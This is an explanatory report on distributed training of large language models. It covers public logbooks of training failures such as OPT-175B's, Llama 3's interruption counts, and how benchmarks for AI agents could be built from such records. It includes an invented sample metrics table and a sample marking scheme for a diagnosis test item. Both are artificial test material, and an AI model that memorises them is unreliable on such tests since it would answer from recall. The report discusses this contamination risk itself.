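# AI agents, distributed training engineering and the diagnosis of failures in large training runs

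## How a training run is spread over many GPUs, and what hardware AI research tests use

Distributed training means training one neural network on many processors at once. Every developer of large language models depends on it, because no single processor has enough memory or speed. The processors are mostly GPUs, chips that carry out huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. A server that holds GPUs, usually eight, is called a node. A training run is a single program that runs on all the nodes together, often for months. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta trained Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights), on 16,384 GPUs over 54 days. It also reports that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, trained a model with 175 billion parameters on 12,288 GPUs.

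Large training runs need engineers to divide the model among the GPUs, keep the machines working and find out why a run has stalled, slowed or become unstable. This work is skilled and expensive, and it is an obvious candidate for automation by AI agents (language models that work in steps with tools such as a shell or a code editor). Judging how well agents could do it requires some knowledge of what happens inside a run.

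### One training step

A training run repeats the same step many thousands of times. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text layer by layer and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures the model's error. For one token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that actually came next, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 0.69 and 1/4 gives 1.39.

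The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for every weight, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It needs the activations, the intermediate results that the forward pass left in memory. On a single GPU the optimizer could then update the weights, but when training is spread over many GPUs, different groups of GPUs have processed different text and hold different gradients, so they must first exchange these gradients and add them together.

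The usual optimizer is Adam, or a close relative. For each weight w it keeps a running average m of past gradients and a running average v of their squares, and it applies the update

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (Adam also corrects m and v for having started at zero.) A weight whose gradients have been large and erratic therefore moves less than one whose gradients have been small and steady.

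*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes the same sequence at Meta. Each replica, a group of thousands of GPUs that together hold one copy of the model, runs the forward and backward passes on its own data. Each rank (a numbered process, usually one per GPU) then sums its gradients with those of the same-numbered ranks in the other replicas and updates its own weights. Some steps end with a save to storage. A normal step takes about 20 seconds.

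### Why one GPU is not enough

The memory needed follows from the number of bytes that each parameter occupies. In mixed-precision training, the weights used for the main arithmetic take 2 bytes each and the gradients another 2. Adam adds a more exact 4-byte copy of the weight, 4 bytes for m and 4 for v. This 12-byte total matches the statement by Wan and colleagues that Adam needs six times the memory of the weights. Altogether that makes 16 bytes per parameter, and

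405 billion × 16 bytes ≈ 6.5 TB,

which fills 81 GPUs of 80 GB each before a single activation has found a place. Activations come on top and grow with the amount of text in the batch. Engineers can save room by discarding some of them and computing them again in the backward pass, or by moving data to the ordinary memory of the server.

The 4-byte copy is needed because rounding to 2 bytes can erase small updates. Bfloat16, a common 2-byte format, covers about the same range as the standard 4-byte format but keeps only two or three significant digits. The next value it can represent above 1 is about 1.008, so if a weight is 1 and the optimizer adds 0.001, the result rounds back to 1 and the update is lost. In the 4-byte copy, such updates accumulate until they are large enough to change the 2-byte weight. Some developers use 1-byte formats for the large matrix multiplications to gain speed.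 One common 1-byte format has steps of 0.125 between 1 and 2 and a largest value of 448, so software has to rescale each block of numbers to fit. On an H100, the NVIDIA GPU in many of these clusters, halving the bytes per number roughly doubles the peak rate of arithmetic. It also halves the traffic for any values sent in the smaller format.

Even if a large model fit in one GPU's memory, training it on that GPU would take too long. Llama 3's 54 days on 16,384 GPUs come to about 2,400 years of GPU time.

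### How GPUs exchange numbers

GPUs that share a model communicate mostly through collective operations, communication steps that a whole group of ranks must join. If one rank fails to arrive, the others wait. Suppose that GPU A holds the numbers (1, 2) and GPU B holds (3, 4). The main operations then give these results:

| Operation | Result on A | Result on B | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-reduce | (4, 6) | (4, 6) | Summing gradients |
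| Reduce-scatter | 4 | 6 | Summing gradients when each GPU keeps only a part |
| All-gather | (1, 2, 3, 4) | (1, 2, 3, 4) | Reassembling weights stored in pieces |
| All-to-all | (1, 3) | (2, 4) | Sending tokens to the GPUs that will process them |
| Broadcast from A | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | Giving all GPUs the same starting values |

A reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather has the same effect as an all-reduce, and many sharding methods depend on this. NVIDIA's NCCL library provides general versions of these operations. *CommBench* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that many companies still maintain their own communication code because a general library cannot exploit the particular traffic pattern of every model.

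### Ways of dividing the work

Data parallelism is the simplest method. Each GPU, or group of GPUs, has a full copy of the model and receives a different part of the batch. With four copies and 64 passages of text, each copy processes 16. If the copies compute gradients of 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 for one weight, an all-reduce gives all of them the average, 0.3, so the copies stay identical after the update.

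Plain copies waste memory, since each one stores the same optimizer state. The Zero Redundancy Optimizer (ZeRO) removes the duplication by sharding, which means storing different pieces on different GPUs. At 16 bytes per parameter, a full copy of a model with 8 billion parameters needs 128 GB, too much for an 80 GB card. With eight GPUs, ZeRO-1 reduces this to 44 GB per GPU by sharding the optimizer state. ZeRO-2 also shards the gradients, which reduces it to 30 GB, and ZeRO-3 also shards the weights, which reduces it to 16 GB. PyTorch's Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP) works like ZeRO-3. Both add communication, because the GPUs must all-gather each layer's weights before computing that layer. They discard the gathered weights afterwards.

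Tensor parallelism divides individual matrices among GPUs. Suppose a layer computes 3 × 2 + 5 × 4. One GPU holds the weight 2 and computes 3 × 2 = 6, another holds the weight 4 and computes 5 × 4 = 20, and an all-reduce gives both the sum, 26. Real layers do this with matrices thousands of numbers wide. The exchange happens inside every layer, in both the forward and backward passes, so engineers normally keep a tensor-parallel group within one node, where the links are fastest.

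In pipeline parallelism, consecutive layers sit on different GPUs. A model of 80 layers might have layers 1 to 20 on the first GPU, 21 to 40 on the second, and so on. Only the activations at the boundaries need to move between GPUs, which suits slower links. But the last GPU sits idle until the first three have finished. Engineers therefore split the batch into microbatches that pass through the GPUs one after another. With p stages and m microbatches, a simple schedule leaves each GPU idle for a fraction (p − 1)/(m + p − 1) of the time. With four stages, that is 27% for eight microbatches and 9% for 32.

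Expert parallelism divides the experts of a mixture-of-experts model among GPUs. In these models, a small router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. With 64 experts on eight GPUs, each GPU holds eight. One all-to-all operation sends the tokens to their experts, and another returns the results. The volumes are uneven because the router may favour some experts. Ma and colleagues cite a production mixture-of-experts model in which communication took 43.6% of the forward pass during training.

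Context parallelism splits the text across GPUs. For example, a document of 256,000 tokens can be split into eight pieces of 32,000, one per GPU. Attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, still has to work across the whole document, so the GPUs exchange intermediate results.

Large runs combine several of these methods. For example, a run with eight-way tensor parallelism, 16 pipeline stages and 128 data-parallel copies uses 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 GPUs. Each copy of a 405-billion-parameter model is then split over 8 × 16 = 128 GPUs and takes about 51 GB on each. Sharding the optimizer state across the 128 copies reduces this to about 13 GB. Neither figure includes activations.

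Where each method is used depends heavily on the network. Salpekar and colleagues report that in Meta's cluster, the delay between two GPUs in different racks is 7 times as long as within a rack, rising to 15 times between zones of a data centre and 30 times between buildings. Meta therefore keeps each replica inside one building or zone, so that only the gradient sums between replicas cross the longer links.

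### Checkpoints and utilization

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the full training state, from which a run can restart after a failure. It has to include the weights, the optimizer's averages and the position in the data, or the restarted run would behave differently. The full-precision weights and Adam's two averages take 12 bytes per parameter, so a checkpoint of a 405-billion-parameter model is about 4.9 TB.

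Saving that much data can hold up training, so engineers save only at intervals. Wan and colleagues mention 30 minutes or 100 steps as typical. A failure loses half an interval of work on average, so with 30-minute intervals a run on 16,384 GPUs loses 15 minutes, or 4,096 GPU-hours. Wan and colleagues cite a figure from Meta that hardware fails about every 2.78 hours at that scale, so the loss recurs many times in a run. ByteDance's system saves after every step and slows training by less than 0.9%. It keeps backup copies on other machines in the cluster, so a restarted job doesn't have to fetch its state from slow remote storage. It places the copies so that one fault is unlikely to destroy both the original and the backup.

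The standard measure of how well a run uses its hardware is model FLOPS utilization (MFU). It is the arithmetic strictly required to train the model on the tokens processed each second, divided by the GPUs' peak rate. A common estimate is that each token requires 6 operations per parameter, 2 for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs 48 billion operations per token. Eight H100s can perform roughly 8 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so a node that processes 70,000 tokens per second has an MFU of 42%. Waiting for other GPUs lowers MFU, and so does recomputing activations, because MFU doesn't count the repeated arithmetic. The share of time in which a GPU is busy is a different measure and is usually higher.

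### What the engineer does

Much of the work comes before the first step:

- Choosing the split. The model must fit in memory with some headroom, and the heaviest traffic should stay inside a node. Programs and agents can search for a good split; *Beyond the Trial-and-Error Loop* (2026), for instance, reminds its tuning agent that spreading expert-parallel groups over several nodes slows their all-to-all exchanges.
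- Writing or adapting kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU, along with the communication code, wherever the standard libraries are too slow.
- Trying out changes to the algorithm. At ByteDance the run itself begins with a small warm-up stage for this purpose, on fewer copies of the model.
- Testing the machines and reserving spares. Without spares, Meta's system could take up to five minutes just to find new GPUs after a failure.
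- Getting the job to start at all. At Meta the opening of network connections took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

Once the run is under way, the work changes in kind:

- Watching the loss, the MFU and the telemetry (the logs, metrics and traces) of the machines.
- Finding faulty hardware, removing it and restarting from a checkpoint.
- Deciding what to do when the loss jumps, for example whether to skip some of the data or change a setting.
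- Installing new code. ByteDance's engineers sometimes go back a few steps on purpose after a restart, to check that the new version reproduces the old loss curve bit for bit.
- Moving from one stage of training to the next. The mixture of data changes, and in a later stage the length of the text may grow from 8,000 tokens to 256,000, with more machines and new code to handle it.

Wan and colleagues counted incidents across ByteDance's language-model training jobs over three months and found that 9,582 of them (17.3%) were restarts that engineers chose to make to change code or data. One job on 1,000 GPUs started 28 times in ten days, sometimes because of faults and sometimes because of changes. Its MFU rose during that time as engineers retuned the split and added faster kernels. They could not have settled all of this beforehand, because a split that looks best in a small trial is often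 not the best at full size.

### The hardware in tests of agents

Tests of agents on machine-learning research use much smaller machines. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *MLE-bench*, set agents 75 past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, asked agents to replicate 20 research papers from scratch. PaperBench's rules leave hardware and time open, so its figures in the table below describe the original experiments. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) later gave its agents one H20 GPU and 24 hours per paper. RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks from 2024, used more hardware. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, list it at 640 GB of GPU memory, which corresponds to eight 80 GB cards. Their own test withholds the central method of each of five recent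 papers and asks agents to beat older methods. They chose a single GPU for it so that others could repeat the test without a cluster.

Most of the tests from 2026 use one GPU as well. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) have an agent train a small base model further to raise its score on one benchmark. The best agent averaged 23.2%. *TrainExplorer* (2026) kept the same limits in November and reports 32.9% for a newer agent, Claude Opus 4.8. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) uses AIRS-Bench, a collection of 20 tasks from published papers. *1GC-7RC* (2026), short for "one graphic card, seven research challenges", uses an 80 GB A100. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) have agents improve a small pretraining program for nine goals, such as fewer parameters or less memory.

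Other tests provide several GPUs. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) has 19 tasks built from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small GPT-2 model to a fixed loss in the shortest time. The agent starts from each record and must reproduce the next one on a node of eight H100s. In *RSI-Master* (2026), agents are given a base model of 4 billion or 35 billion parameters to improve, with eight GPUs for the larger. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) provides four or eight simulated H100s that replay recorded training runs, and measures how long the agent takes to reach a correct answer.

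Only two of the tests use more than one node, and both are about writing code. CommBench has 101 tasks in GPU communication, such as implementing an all-reduce, and part of its hardware is separate nodes joined by a fast network. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) has a part where agents write distributed versions of 20 machine-learning models, which are then timed on up to 16 GPUs. Zhao and colleagues name training on more than one node as a direction for future tasks.

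| Test | Hardware | Time or other limit | More than one node? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 640 GB of GPU memory | 8–32 hours | No | Garikaparthi and colleagues |
| MLE-bench | One A10 (24 GB) | 24 hours | No | Chan and colleagues |
| PaperBench | One A10 | 12 hours | No | Starace and colleagues |
| NanoGPT speedrun tasks | Eight H100s | 60 minutes per solution, at most 20 hours per agent run | No | Zhao and colleagues |
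| ResearchGym | One GPU | 12–24 hours | No | Garikaparthi and colleagues |
| PostTrainBench | One H100 | 10 hours | No | Rank and colleagues |
| AIRS-Bench | One H200 | 24 hours | No | *AI Research Preference Models* |
| RSI-Master | One H100 or eight H20s | 12 hours | No | *RSI-Master* |
| Auto-Research Arena | One A100 (80 GB) | 10 minutes of training per candidate, 100 experiments | No | Chen and colleagues |
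| ComputeWise | Four simulated H100s, eight in one task | Scored on time; a careful schedule takes 1.6 to 9.1 hours | No | Pakhomov and colleagues |
| CommBench | Eight B300s in one node; GH200 and MI325X nodes on a network | One attempt in the main ranking | Yes, in part | Ma and colleagues |
| HPCAgent-Bench, distributed models | 1–16 GPUs on four nodes | 50 million tokens per task | Yes | Budanaz and colleagues |

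Agents do not always use all the GPUs they are given. In 2024, Chan and colleagues gave an agent running GPT-4o a second GPU, and the agent never tried to use it in the logs they read. Agents in 2026 do start jobs on several GPUs at once, though every job in ComputeWise still fits on one GPU. Claude Opus 5.5, asked which of nine optimizers to adopt, kept its four GPUs busy 93% of the time and reached the right answer after 19 hours. A careful engineer would have needed four hours, since most of the candidates had visibly failed within half an hour. Across eight models, Pakhomov and colleagues found that 52% of GPU time went into work the answer required, 22% went into work it did not require, and 26% was idle. A harness that made the agent plan first, then used ordinary code to start and stop jobs, removed over 80% of the excess time in the five models they tried it on.

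## The OPT-175B logbook and other public records of training runs

Outsiders know about trouble in large training runs mostly because some engineers have published their working notes. The best-known example is the logbook of OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Meta trained the model at the end of 2021 and released it in May 2022 as an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3. In *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, Meta AI said it was releasing all its development notes in line with the guidelines of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition.

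### What the OPT-175B logbook contains

The logbook is 114 pages long. The engineers on call wrote it while the model was training, and according to a commenter in nharada's Hacker News thread, they added each new entry at the top of one document. Some entries are a single line, and the course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training* reproduce several of these, such as "Node down - requeue for 12.52a" and "We need to swap out 68." Other entries explain why the team changed a setting or stopped a run, which a plot of the loss can't show.

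The team had 1,024 A100 GPUs (the NVIDIA generation before the H100) for three months. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that the run used 992 of them, or 124 nodes, and combined FSDP with tensor parallelism. Training took place in Microsoft's Azure cloud from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022. Glenn Lockwood's notes, *OPT-175B*, compare the total arithmetic with the reported speed of 147 trillion operations per second on each GPU. At that speed the training needed about 33 days of computing, so the cluster did useful work for 52% of the time if the run took 63 days (the calendar dates) or 59% if it took 56 (Susan Zhang's figure). The GPUs were probably running for a larger share of the time than this, because *OPT* gives 147 trillion as the highest speed reached and the estimate leaves out steps that the engineers ran and later discarded.

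Before the main run, the team made "kitchen-sink" runs on a smaller model to test its code and data, and these exposed serious problems in the dataset. Zhang and colleagues dropped parts of one text collection because they tended to cause jumps in the gradients of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. A bug in the tensor-parallel code also spoiled some of the early runs used to choose settings. A test on one GPU would have missed this bug because the model isn't split there. The engineers had no time for a broad search of settings at full size, so they stayed close to those other teams had published. An early full-scale attempt, run 11, still went badly enough that they abandoned it for run 12.

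### From symptom to result

The logbook repeatedly records failed machines. A case might start with an entry like "Node failure at ~1950 steps". The job has stopped, and the engineers suspect a faulty machine but don't know which one. They pause the run, test the nodes, take the suspect ones out of service and resume from the last checkpoint. Another entry, "Replaced node-[1,39] in cloud UI", records a repair of this kind. The team put the cost of keeping about a thousand GPUs waiting at $2,500 an hour.

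Zhang and colleagues count at least 35 manual restarts and over 100 replaced hosts (servers) in two months, in a cluster of 128 hosts. From the difference between these counts, they estimate at least 70 automatic restarts, which assumes roughly one bad host per restart. Manual and automatic restarts together averaged about one every 14 hours. In one update, the engineers wrote that infrastructure problems had "dominated the last two weeks of the team's time".

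In the week after Thanksgiving 2021, gradients kept overflowing and the loss scale hit its minimum. OPT kept its weights in a 2-byte format called FP16, whose smallest positive value is about 0.00000006. Many gradients are smaller than that and would round to zero. To prevent this, the software multiplies the loss by a loss scale before the backward pass, which enlarges every gradient by the same factor, and then divides the gradients by that factor before the update. If a gradient exceeds FP16's maximum of 65,504, the software skips the step and lowers the scale, typically by half. After enough steps without an overflow, it raises the scale again. At that rate, ten overflows in a row cut the scale by a factor of about 1,000. If the scale keeps falling, the gradients are still overflowing even when the software hardly enlarges them.

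Zhang and colleagues noticed a correlation between the loss diverging, the loss scale crashing towards zero, and the norm (overall size) of the final layer's activations shooting up. They restarted from earlier checkpoints with a lower learning rate, choosing checkpoints where the loss scale was still at least 1.0 and after which the activation norm fell instead of growing without limit. The job then recovered, but neither the correlation nor the recovery shows what caused the divergence.

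The team also tried replacing the optimizer in the middle of the run. Plain stochastic gradient descent moves each weight by the learning rate times its gradient, without Adam's running averages. The loss soon stopped improving, so the engineers went back to AdamW, the version of Adam they had started with. Zhang and colleagues list these changes and what followed:

| Change during the run | What followed |
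|---|---|
| Lower learning rate, restart from an earlier checkpoint | Training recovered and continued |
| Gradient clipping threshold cut from 1.0 to 0.3, early in training | Better stability |
| Loss scale reset | Recovery from some divergences but not all |
| Plain stochastic gradient descent in place of AdamW | Progress soon stalled; the team switched back |
| Newer version of Megatron, NVIDIA's training library | Less growth in activation norms, higher speed |

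Gradient clipping shrinks the whole gradient whenever its norm exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, a gradient of norm 1.2 shrinks to a quarter of its size, so one extreme batch has less influence. The engineers made all these changes to a single run, with no unchanged copy for comparison, so the right-hand column is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Other public records

Few records like this exist. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024), a list by Stas Bekman and Sam Foreman, had six entries in February 2024, one of them an appendix to a paper.

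Two of the six come from BigScience, the research collaboration behind BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters. BigScience (2022) started the run on 11 March 2022 on a French public supercomputer with 416 A100s, of which it kept 32 in reserve. It copied the main training log to a public page every hour. The metric files in BigScience's *tr11-176B-logs* (2022) start on the first day, and BigScience was still adding to them on 2 July. Written chronicles accompany the metrics. These records include the readings themselves, which OPT's logbook mostly lacks.

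BigScience also published its failures. In earlier experiments with a model of 104 billion parameters, training kept breaking down within a few thousand steps. *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*, from the same handbook as the list, traces this to the random initial weights. Their standard deviation was 0.02, the software's default, which was far too large for a model of that width. Each output of a layer is a sum of thousands of products. If the layer's inputs have a typical size of 1, the sum has a typical size of about the standard deviation times the square root of the width. At OPT-175B's width of 12,288, a standard deviation of 0.02 gives 2.2, so the layer more than doubles the typical size of the values. Zhang and colleagues used 0.006 for most of OPT's layers, which gives 0.67.

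LLM360, a project that publishes the intermediate stages of its models, released checkpoints from two loss spikes in the training of K2, a model with 65 billion parameters. Its model card *K2 Spike 2* describes both spikes. The first began after checkpoint 160 and lasted about 34 checkpoints. LLM360 went back to checkpoint 160, and training was normal until a second spike began at checkpoint 186 and lasted about eight checkpoints. For every checkpoint inside a spike, LLM360 also released the matching one from the normal run. The model card gives no cause for the spikes, and LLM360 describes loss spikes as still little understood.

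Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) complains that published research reports "only show what worked". It covers SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. According to Tim Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), its training took 24 days with two-way tensor parallelism and 192 data-parallel copies, which makes 384 GPUs. The *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) summarises three problems:

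- Training slowed because of storage. The team moved the data to drives inside the nodes and kept a spare node ready, which cut the downtime after a failure from 1.5 hours to nothing.
- It kept slowing down anyway. The program that fed in the data was building an index that grew with the number of steps, so a short trial would have looked healthy. The team replaced the program.
- After 1 trillion tokens, the model was worse than expected. The GPUs that shared a matrix had all used the same random seed, when each should have had its own. The team had to start again from the beginning.

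If two GPUs each initialize half of a matrix with the same seed, the halves can start out with identical numbers. No error appears, and the loss still falls. At the speed in Kellogg's thread, 14,000 tokens per second on each GPU, training on the discarded trillion tokens would have taken a little over two days, or about 20,000 GPU-hours. The bug can occur with as few as two GPUs, so testing whether agents would find it takes very little hardware.

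Hugging Face wrote the playbook when it already knew the answers, so it is clearer than a logbook but records fewer wrong guesses. Newer public material includes guides to the work as well as accounts of particular runs. Imbue's *From bare metal to a 70B model*, last updated in April 2026, comes with scripts for setting up a cluster. Foreman's *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (2026) covers failures, shared file systems and automatic restarts for users of Argonne National Laboratory's supercomputers.

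### Turning an entry into a test item

A record like OPT's can be used to test agents. The evaluator cuts it off at the moment the symptom appears, gives the agent the data that the engineers had at that point, and asks for a diagnosis and a next action. OPT's newest entries are at the top, so the evaluator has to remove everything above the chosen entry. File names and run labels can also reveal what happened later. For example, an agent that sees the label 12.52a can guess that run 12 continued after the trouble in 12.10.

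For the divergence described above, the examiner might say that the loss has just jumped on 992 GPUs, that the learning rate is at its planned value, and that the hardware monitor shows no errors. The agent would also get the state at the last five checkpoints. The numbers here are invented to fit the pattern that Zhang and colleagues describe:

| Steps before the alarm | Loss | Loss scale | Final-layer activation norm (start = 100) |
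|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.20 | 16 | 100 |
| 750 | 2.19 | 8 | 99 |
| 500 | 2.19 | 2 | 140 |
| 250 | 2.20 | 0.5 | 230 |
| 0 | 2.61 | 0.001 | 900 |

The latest checkpoint that looks healthy on every measure is 750 steps back. At 500 steps back, the loss scale passes the team's test, but the activation norm is climbing. At 250 steps back, the loss scale is already below 1, but the loss still seems normal, so someone who looks only at the loss would restart there.

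Restarting from an earlier checkpoint also discards work. OPT's schedule of 300 billion tokens in batches of 2 million comes to 150,000 steps, or about 19 seconds per step over 33 days of computing. Going back 750 steps discards four hours of work, worth about $10,000 at the team's rate. Going back 1,000 steps discards another 80 minutes, but that is a smaller mistake than restarting from a checkpoint from which the run will fail again.

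A marking scheme could then look like this:

| The agent | Points |
|---|---|
| Sees that the loss scale and activation norm changed before the loss | 2 |
| Diagnoses numerical instability and admits that its origin is unproven | 2 |
| Proposes a check for bad data or faulty hardware, such as replaying the same batches on other nodes | 2 |
| Restarts 750 steps back (1 point for 500 or 1,000) | 2 |
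| Lowers the learning rate and names the readings that would show failure | 2 |

An agent that resumes from the latest checkpoint, or deletes the older ones, should get zero whatever else it writes. Examiners should also avoid giving the agent such a tidy table. Part of the OPT team's achievement was thinking to look at the activation norm at all, and an agent given four well-chosen columns doesn't have to decide what to look at. A harder version would let the agent query a database with hundreds of metrics and count the time against it.

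### Weak points of such tests

Meta put the logbook online in 2022 and others have quoted it since, so it is very likely in the training data of current models. A model could recall that the OPT team lowered the learning rate and answer without using the table. Altered copies of an item can expose this. If one copy shows a flat activation norm and memory errors on a single node, an agent that still recommends a lower learning rate is answering from memory. A better remedy is to use records that no model has seen, but most of those are inside the companies. OpenAI has a private test of this kind, built from its own past problems.

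A diagnosis is harder to mark when the engineers never found the cause. Ai2's *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints* notes that instability can come from the data, the model design or the arithmetic. In a talk published by AI Engineer, a speaker describes unexplained crashes from communication timeouts that struck while all the metrics looked good. At first the team replaced nodes, out of what the speaker calls paranoia, but later learned that it was sometimes best to let the job crash and carry on. An examiner should give marks for naming a cause only where someone has confirmed it, as with BigScience's starting weights or Hugging Face's random seeds. For other items, the examiner should mark the action and the check that the agent proposes. Kempner Institute's *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* describes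 a good example of such a check, in which researchers trained small models from identical starting weights on the same data in the same order, so any difference had to come from the number format.

Most written entries also lack the raw telemetry. An engineer who writes that a node is bad has already interpreted the data, so an agent that reads the entry doesn't have to do the hard part of the diagnosis. BigScience's files are the best public alternative because they include both metrics and a chronicle, and an examiner can cut both off at the same point. ComputeWise, the scheduling test with simulated H100s, shows that recorded runs can work as a benchmark, although their failures are simpler than those in the logbook.

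A more basic difficulty is that a run's history shows the result of only the action its team took. The OPT team lowered the learning rate and the run recovered, but skipping some data might have worked just as well and cost less. An agent marked only on whether it matched the team's choice would lose marks for a better idea. K2's paired checkpoints help because they show two branches, one where training continued through the spike and one where it restarted. Researchers could also start new branches from checkpoints like these, but they would need the optimizer's averages as well as the weights. At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state of a 65-billion-parameter model takes 1,040 GB, so even the smallest such experiment needs two nodes of 80 GB GPUs.

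*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2024) reproduces two instabilities seen in large models by training small models at high learning rates. Small models take less compute to train, so for these two instabilities an examiner could try every plausible action and rank the results. It is less clear how far the ranking would hold for a large run. The abstract of a talk on OPT-175B for the @Scale engineering conferences lists the limits of transferring results from small experiments among the talk's topics.

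Finally, people seldom publish records of failed runs. Apart from BigScience's early experiments, every run on Bekman and Foreman's list produced a finished model. Items drawn from such records would lead examiners to expect that a rollback and a smaller learning rate will fix a run, when the right decision is sometimes to abandon it, as the OPT team did with run 11. It is also possible to give up too early. BigScience's file *Lessons learned* describes an experiment in which the loss took about 2,000 steps to recover from a huge spike, though it adds that most runs do not recover. A fair set of items would therefore include some where it is best to stop and some where it is best to wait. The existing logs could supply a few of each, but for more, laboratories would have to release the records of runs they abandoned, perhaps after a year or two, when the details are no longer commercially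 sensitive.

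## How failures grow with scale in Llama 3's 54-day run

OPT-175B's training run restarted about every 14 hours on 992 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports on a Meta run that used more than sixteen times as many. It counts the interruptions during 54 days of pretraining the 405-billion-parameter model and sorts the unexpected ones by cause, though it doesn't include a diary of the run. Readers can use these counts to estimate how often a job of any size will fail, and how rarely a test on a few GPUs will run into the same problems.

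### What interrupted the run

The job stopped 466 times. Operators and maintenance software caused 47 of these stops on purpose, for example to upgrade firmware or change the dataset. The other 419 were unexpected:

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35.3% |
| GPU main memory | 72 | 17.2% |
| Other GPU faults, including overheating and silent data corruption | 48 | 11.5% |
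| Software bugs and dependencies | 56 | 13.4% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8.4% |
| Unplanned maintenance of a server | 32 | 7.6% |
| Other server parts, such as network cards, drives and power supplies | 21 | 5.0% |
| Communication timeouts of unknown cause | 7 | 1.7% |

The shares in this table are the counts divided by 419. Meta reports 30.1% for faulty GPUs, which doesn't match its own count, and 58.7% for all GPU problems, which come to 64% by its counts. It attributes about 78% of the interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware issues. Adding GPU problems, server parts and unplanned maintenance gives 77%, or 85% with switches and cables included.

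The run stopped every few hours but still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. It lost less than 130 of its 1,296 hours, or under 17 minutes per interruption, even if interruptions caused all the lost time. Engineers had to intervene significantly only three times, whereas the OPT team had restarted its much smaller run by hand at least 35 times. So by 2024, ordinary software at Meta already handled most routine recovery, and an AI agent could add little there. An agent would be more useful for unusual failures that the software can't handle, or for writing such software for a new cluster.

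The count leaves out GPUs that slow down without stopping, although one slow GPU can hold back thousands of others. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software, cites measurements in which slowdowns from network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average.

### From 16,384 GPUs to one

Llama 3's training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days (1,296 hours), or one every 3.1 hours. With 16,384 GPUs, that is one per 50,700 GPU-hours, so a single GPU would run for almost six years on average before an interruption. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses nearly the same figure, 50,000 hours per H100. Meta writes that it used "up to" 16,000 GPUs, so the true number of GPU-hours per interruption is lower if part of the run used fewer.

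Wan and colleagues, like many others, give 2.78 hours as the average time between hardware failures. That figure is the run's 1,296 hours divided by all 466 interruptions, including the planned ones and those caused by software bugs. If hardware caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions, it stopped the job about every four hours.

The usual model for a job of another size is

mean time to failure of the job = M / N,

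where M is the mean time to failure per GPU and N is the number of GPUs. The model assumes that every GPU has the same small chance of failing in any given hour, regardless of its age and of what happens to the others. It also assumes that one failure stops the whole job, which is true of ordinary synchronous training. Ten times as many GPUs then produce ten times as many failures per hour. The chance of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − e^(−Nt/M). With M = 50,700 hours, this gives:

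| GPUs | Mean time to failure | Chance of a failure in an eight-hour test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 years | 0.016% |
| 8 | 264 days | 0.13% |
| 512 | 4.1 days | 7.8% |
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 92% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | Over 99.99% |

An evaluator would have to run about 800 eight-hour tests on eight GPUs to expect one such failure. Even an agent that used the full 20 hours of a NanoGPT speedrun task on eight H100s would encounter one 0.3% of the time. Scores on these tests therefore provide almost no information about how an agent handles failing hardware.

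### How far the model holds

Reports on other clusters provide a check on the Llama 3 figures. *Unicron* (2024) gives failure rates for groups of 128 GPUs on Alibaba's cloud. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, collects figures for BLOOM and the Acme data centre. Salpekar and colleagues report on a later Meta job that used about 32,000 GPUs. The most detailed public account of a medium-sized cluster is *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) by Lablup, which makes software for managing GPU clusters. It covers a cluster of 63 nodes (504 B200 GPUs), with 60 nodes used to train a 102-billion-parameter model and three kept as spares.

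| Job or cluster | GPUs | Time between failures | GPU-hours per failure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | 128 | 1–7 days | 3,100–21,500 | *Unicron* |
| BLOOM | 384 | 3.5–7 days | 32,000–65,000 | *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* |
| 60-node training | 480 | 56 hours | 27,000 | Lablup |
| OPT-175B | 992 | 14 hours | 14,000 | Zhang and colleagues |
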